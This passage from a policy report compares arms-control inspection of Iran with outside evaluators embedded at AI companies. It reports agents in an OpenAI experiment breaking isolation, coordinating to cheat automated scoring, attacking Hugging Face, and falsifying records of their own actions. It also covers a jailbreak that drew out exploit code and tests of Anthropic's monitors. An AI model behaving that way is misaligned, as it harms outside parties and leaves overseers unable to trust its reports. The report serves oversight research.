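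Iran and Western governments similarly disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV). The foreign ministry's spokesman has said that bombing physically blocked access to the sites (Mohammed (2026), in *Grossi*). The Western governments reply that the agency sees no technical reason to stay away, and that threats do not cancel a safeguards agreement.

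Iran has the better case that the United States broke the deal first, since it withdrew while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. But that does not justify everything Iran did afterward. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974 and did not depend on the deal, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, before the attacks began. Iran's foreign ministry attributes the non-compliance to the attacks, but it leaves out six years of unanswered questions about undeclared sites.

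Iran's security argument is harder to dismiss. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats to attack its nuclear facilities, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. If Iran tells the inspectors where its uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies will know where to bomb. But a government hiding a weapons programme would make the same argument.

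### Did the trigger deter anything?

Iran kept to the uranium limits for three and a half years under the threat of snapback sanctions. It was also hoping for the trade and investment the deal had promised, and nobody can tell how much each motive mattered. The threat did not stop the breaches that began in 2019.

The American withdrawal had weakened snapback by then. In the earlier algebra, snapback was meant to bring r, the chance of a response, close to 1. But L, the loss from being punished, includes only the harm that punishment adds. In the example where a cheater gains 10 or loses 30, if American sanctions are already inflicting 20 of that 30 whatever Iran does, snapback adds only 10, and the chance of punishment needed to deter cheating rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Iran was also gaining much less from good behaviour than before.

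The value of r was not close to 1 either. The sanctions returned automatically after a complaint, but whether to complain was a political choice. Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute process in January 2020 and did not take the dispute to the Security Council for more than five years. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most Council members said it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

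The Europeans waited because snapback would restore all six resolutions at once, and Iran had said it would then stop complying. Using it over the first few kilograms above the limit would have ended the remaining limits and probably much of the remaining inspection. Iran could therefore exceed the limits a little more each time, and no single step seemed worth ending the deal over. By the time the breach was large enough to justify the penalty, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several bombs.

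Smaller penalties, each tied to a particular limit and easy to reverse, might have worked better early on. The deal allowed something like this, because a government with an unresolved complaint could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The Europeans could have restored a few of their own sanctions. This might not have made much difference to a country already under heavy American sanctions, but it would at least have penalized Iran's first steps past the limits.

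The deal also had no comparable penalty for the other side. When the United States left, Iran could not make anyone sanction Washington. It could only withhold the restraint and inspector access it had promised, and it withheld both.

Snapback got around the Security Council veto, but Russia and China found other ways to obstruct the sanctions. They do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and they have held up the UN committee that should oversee them. The committee has no chair and is largely paralysed, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Even when a rule restores a legal obligation automatically, governments still have to search ships and freeze accounts.

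### Did using it cost the inspectors their access?

Snapback, the automatic return of sanctions, probably set inspection back somewhat. The Cairo agreement was the only written plan for getting inspectors back into the bombed sites, and Iran abandoned it after the sanctions returned. The European threat may also have helped produce the agreement, since Iran signed during the 30-day countdown to sanctions. If so, the threat of sanctions helped inspection more than imposing them did. The October expiry of the snapback power made matters worse, because it forced the Europeans to decide less than three weeks after the signing, before anyone could see whether Iran would keep its word.

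Still, the dates do not support blaming snapback for most of the loss. Iran ended the wider inspections in February 2021, more than four years before snapback, under pressure from American sanctions. It had been refusing access to the bombed sites since June 2025. After snapback, it kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites for five months. The agency stopped all its inspections twice, both times because of bombing.

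Iran is already under the sanctions, so they are now a poor threat, and the referral of September 2026 added little. Lifting them could still be worth something to Iran, whose president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that month that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. A new agreement would have to start with finding Iran's stockpile, whereas in 2015 inspectors had already measured it.

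## What can outside evaluators now see inside AI companies, and what can they do about it?

Outside evaluators work at AI companies under contracts that the companies chose to sign, with no treaty behind them. International inspectors, by contrast, had a legal right to enter Iran's bombed sites that Iran could not cancel, even though it could keep them out. In 2026, under these contracts, some evaluators went from testing finished models remotely to working in the offices of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The evaluators found weaknesses, and Anthropic patched some of them. But no company appears to have said publicly that an evaluator's finding led it to stop a training run or hold back a model.

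### From the finished model to the office

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release by sending it questions through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in the GovAI research institute's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that this reveals little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally. These tests were a bit like the American post at Votkinsk, where inspectors examined what left the plant but never went inside. That was enough for a treaty that banned a particular missile, but an AI model can do harm inside the company before it is released.

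Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case in more detail. Companies use their newest models internally, often long before release, and a model could cause serious trouble during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitors and on how its staff respond to a warning, which an API test doesn't cover. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of July 2026 are good evidence for it.

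That month, hundreds of AI agents in an internal OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Evaluators with access only to models planned for release would not have tested it.

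By then, evaluators had begun to look further inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has carried out most of the assessments inside AI companies so far. It reported that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the omissions it flagged.

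### One person for three weeks

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. Anthropic gave the employee substantial access to internal information and made staff available for questions.

The exercise uncovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic has since patched some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the company's major claims. This is encouraging, but one person working for three weeks could test only part of the monitoring system, and a longer search would probably have found more.

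### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on site over three visits.

OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible because of design mistakes. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

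North Korea could hide a log book from arms inspectors, but the inspectors did not have to worry that the log book would change its own entries. An evaluator at an AI company has to consider both whether the company is being honest and whether its models have tampered with the evidence, which could happen even if every employee is cooperating.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

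The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought of the agents under investigation, which are the reasoning a model writes out as it works. To read them all on site, each person would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data was also missing some of the investigated agents' activity.

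OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report to the company included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. METR took no fee for the work, though it used about $400,000 in free API credits.

The investigators' complaints had some effect. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI also says their assessment informed its own analysis.

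METR depends on invitations from AI companies. It knew that its report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after the next incident, and it says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A government can also keep treaty inspectors out, but their mandate continues even if the government disliked their last report.

A more thorough investigation would also have tried to explain why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR would also like experiments that remove part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

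The incident suggests that an evaluator might get only a few days' warning. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. An evaluator who was already on site and watching their messages would have had about three days to notice the problem and persuade someone to act. The investigators first arrived on 29 July, 18 days after the attack began, when even a power to halt would have been useless to them.

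### What the companies promised

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

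Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Both have inside access, but only the bank supervisors have authority, because they work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the idea.

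Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The company should not own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
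- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the board. Companies should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive a dispute.
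- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

None of the five conditions includes a power to halt. The signatories wanted evaluators to be able to see and speak freely, and they described embedded evaluation as a complement to other kinds of oversight.

OpenAI published its own list four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. The delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but if the finding is about the company's conduct, it mostly gives the company time to prepare an answer.

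Charnock and colleagues break the arrangements down into seven questions:

| Design question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
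| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after particular events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
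| Where can they take a concern? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board, a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if all else fails |

Model alignment here refers to whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than deceiving them or cheating at its tasks. The last row covers escalation, and its strongest option is only a referral.

### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

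On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to help OpenAI monitor and debug it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitors to follow |
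| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, and a model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without properly doing the task. Both subjects are important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do something similar to reward hacking. METR can also set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

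Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but helping a company debug its training is a different job from telling the public whether that training is safe.

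The assessments are short. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week project starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Neither project provides the continuous presence that GovAI recommends.

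OpenAI also decides who comes in and what they see. Each member of Transluce's team needs its approval, much as some treaties let a country reject particular inspectors. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The OPCW's challenge inspection reports are also supposed to record obstruction.

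#### Redaction

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most serious restriction in any of the published terms, because the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was one of those models. Transluce's full findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

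#### Talking to staff

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

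Formal confirmation is reasonable because it stops an assessor from publishing rumor as fact. Company approval of the conversations is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding something is unlikely to say so if the company has to know about the conversation first. UN inspectors in Iraq had similar trouble getting scientists to talk privately in 2003.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might learn what employees say to each other about a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

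#### Explaining what is missing

Both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

This is probably the best clause in the agreements. Readers can at least see where the gaps are, and a company that withholds a lot will look like it has something to hide. But readers cannot tell whether the company withheld information because it was embarrassing or because it was commercially sensitive. Blix's warning about Iraq applies here too, because an unexplained gap does not prove anything.

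#### Was this what Altman promised?

Under the published terms, outside evaluators did not have the same access as employees. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx likewise asked people to imagine an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company business only with approved colleagues. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

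OpenAI defends the programme by saying that assessors can use some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the safety claims under examination. It also says the programme fulfils the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, which includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true and is glad that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, but he worries that the company is retreating from a stronger promise made by Altman. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the follow-up with Transluce in 2027 will be a better test of its intentions.

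### How far Anthropic has gone

Anthropic moved faster and gave evaluators more access. On 15 October, about a month after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

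Anthropic kept its right to redact and has used it heavily. On 5 November METR published the first major report based on its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

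Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security has a close commercial parallel here. If METR published everything it saw, Anthropic's competitors would learn how to reproduce its research. METR's solution resembles Coe and Vaynman's suggestion of an outside inspector. METR could also list which important evidence it had to leave out. But readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

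Deeper access may therefore produce a less complete public report. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's documents under the older, more limited terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but redacted nothing. That review contained less information that a competitor would want.

Anthropic has kept the main part of its pledge so far. But Amodei promised ongoing access, and the access is less than two months old.

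### What an outside judgement can establish

The review that Anthropic left unredacted shows what evaluators can do with only a little more information than the public gets. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. They published the review for METR on 20 October but wrote it before the new access began, working only from the company's internal version of the report.

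Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider reading only the public version could not have reached that conclusion, but the reviewers could report it without disclosing the examples.

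Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods behind the claim would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than Anthropic says. The review's agreement should reduce that to about 2% if the review had a 90% chance of detecting a higher risk, but only to about 13% if it had a 40% chance.

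The reviewers also could not check whether the internal report was accurate or complete. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991. METR's six employees at Anthropic are in a better position because they can look for things the company did not write down.

One of the first results of that access was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

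METR published this 113 days after the date in question. A late finding can still correct the record and improve the next assessment, but it is of little use as a warning if, as Amodei writes, AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

### After the finding

An evaluator who finds something alarming can raise it inside the company, publish it, or leave.

Raising a problem internally is the quickest option and the only one that works when the problem involves secret information. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings in any case. Transluce's published terms include no deadline for a reply and no procedure for handling the committee's disagreement.

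Evaluators can put outside pressure on a company by publishing their findings. METR's November assessment of Anthropic alarmed people in the field and added to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Publishing can thus raise r, the chance of a response in the earlier algebra, although other people still have to respond. The redactions weaken this pressure, since a conclusion is easier to dismiss without its evidence.

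Quitting is the weakest threat outside evaluators can make, because the company would then have nobody monitoring it. Transluce and METR do not take payment from OpenAI for their assessments, so they could quit without losing income from it, and a public resignation would embarrass the company. The United States faced a similar choice over whether to leave New START.

The record of what companies have changed is short. The clearest example is that Anthropic patched its monitoring after the March exercise. Anthropic also revised a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a new one dated 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the newer version. METR's criticism plausibly prompted some of the changes. OpenAI also decided to hand over more transcripts in August.

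Criticism does not always lead to a visible change. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR far more evidence for its next review of the subject, but Amodei's pledge and the Hugging Face incident came in between, so it is hard to credit the criticism alone.

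All the known changes required fairly little of the companies, which had their own reasons to make them. Anthropic, like METR, does not want gaps in its monitoring. The Soviets and Americans settled the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk under similar conditions. An evaluator who told a company to abandon an expensive training run while its competitors continued theirs would be asking for much more.

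## Who can halt frontier AI work, and how could inspectors' findings reach them?

A frontier AI developer's executives can stop their own training runs at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it isn't an example of a company stopping because of an evaluator's finding. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely.

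A company's board can overrule its executives. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors to the company's board, which would be a slow way to stop a training run. Charnock and colleagues name both bodies as places to take a serious or unresolved concern, but point out that such a body is only useful if it is independent and can compel the company to act.

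A company that does not want to stop frontier AI work will usually stop only if a government forces it to. The European Commission and the US Commerce Department have some power to do this, but that power mostly covers who may use a model. A company can keep training a model even if nobody outside the company may use it.

### What the European Commission can order

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists its main tools, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the size of the fines:

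| Article | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose |
| 93 | Require the company to fix a problem, or take the model off the market |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

On 11 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

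The Commission can choose whether to use these powers in response to a finding, so a finding sent to it is a referral, though the Commission has much more authority than an AI company's safety committee. A recall would also have done little about the prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

Evaluators can reach the Commission without going through the company. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected violation, and people who work with AI providers can use a separate confidential channel. An evaluator's contract could restrict such reports, so Charnock and colleagues want these contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights.

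It is less clear how quickly the Commission could respond. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was three weeks after the powers took effect, and such a request is only the first step towards an order.

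### Eighteen days in June

The US government has already halted a frontier model without publishing any inspection finding. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

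The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as where such assessments happen. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to.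 So the government may well have had its own finding, but outsiders cannot check it.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a neutral tester could check a claim like this in a few days.

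On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

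The halt therefore produced a fix in less than three weeks. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the fix removed very little danger.

The order's legal basis was also questionable. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while the order covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. At least one company sued over the order.

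Even a sound export control would be an awkward way to stop dangerous training. Anthropic could have obeyed the letter and still kept training new models with its American staff. Rozenshtein adds that such an order can exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

But the threat seems to influence companies. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the government's voluntary review. On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but asked for public standards, advance notice, a chance for companies to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also warned that customers who cannot predict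 the next shutdown may switch to Chinese models.

### Reviews and audits

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned comes from an executive order of 2 June. Companies agreed to the review's terms at the White House in August, but the administration does not plan to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the terms, based on sources and other reports. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies examine it. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be exempt.

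Nolan also mentions a report that the company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the review would act as a temporary hold on internal use, whatever the officials found. But submission would still be voluntary, and no published rule covers what happens if the model does badly. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned that sharing a rulebook only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which those companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

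The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

In December the six signatories agreed to deadlines. Each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The companies only have to hire the auditors by the deadline, and no date is set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor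 model safety'*).

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The audit clause that Charnock and colleagues quote does not provide for halting work after a bad result. Yearly audits could also miss a model that a company trains and replaces between them.

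| Arrangement | Who makes the finding | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Nothing automatic, but the Commission may order fixes, a recall or a fine |
| Commerce Department letter | US officials | Nothing automatic, but officials may require a licence |
| US pre-release review | US officials | No published consequence |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | No published consequence, though a board committee is to review compliance |
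| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the company | No halt in the audit clause |

None of the five has a known enforcement trigger that would halt AI work. The governments with the power to halt it can act without waiting for an inspector, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses

Charnock and colleagues cite as models for AI three other American industries that have had resident inspectors for decades. In two of them, the inspector on site cannot stop the work.

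The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Its access rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, entitles them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees, much like the access Amodei promised evaluators. But the rule gives them no right to shut down the reactor. The inspectors report to the commission, which can order a plant to stop operating or suspend its licence, with immediate effect if safety requires it.

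Bank examiners similarly have access but cannot themselves order a bank to stop a practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, keeps them permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency issues orders to stop a practice under a different provision, 12 U.S.C. § 1818, usually after a hearing. In urgent cases it can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.

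Meat inspectors have much more direct power. A plant may slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present, so production has to stop if the inspector leaves. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, inspectors can condemn carcasses, which the plant must then destroy. Agriculture Department regulations also let them slow or stop the line.

One likely reason for the difference is how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Stopping a slaughter line for an hour loses an hour of work, while shutting a reactor can affect a region's electricity supply, and publicly stopping a bank could cause the panic that the examiner wanted to prevent. Pausing a training run falls somewhere in between. Developers save versions of a model as they train it, so a short pause should not destroy the earlier work, but the computers may sit idle while competitors continue.

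### From a finding to a halt

An AI evaluator's finding could lead to a halt in at least five ways:

- **Publication** leaves the decision to the company, under pressure from customers, employees and governments.
- **Board escalation** takes the finding to people who can overrule management.
- **Government referral** takes it to officials who may have legal powers over the company.
- **A temporary hold** stops the work for a few days while someone else reviews the finding.
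- **An automatic halt** stops the work when a measurable event occurs, and it stays stopped until the company meets set conditions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend the first three in some form, with a government as the last resort. They suggest the evaluator could give the government a largely unredacted report, which would avoid one weakness of publication, but they warn that companies may be less willing to invite evaluators who can do this.

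How well each option works depends on whether it gives timely warning, meaning that detecting a problem, deciding how to respond and acting together take less time than the harm takes to occur. Informal reporting can be very fast when the company agrees. During its exercise in March, METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Governments can be fast too. The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after the release. A quarterly report might arrive months late.

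The time available is harder to estimate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents set up their main message board about three days before the attack. But Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers have traced the behaviour to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. An evaluator who had understood those notes would have had about two months, enough time for a board to meet and probably for a government to investigate. However, a few notes between agents would have looked much less alarming in May than they did after July.

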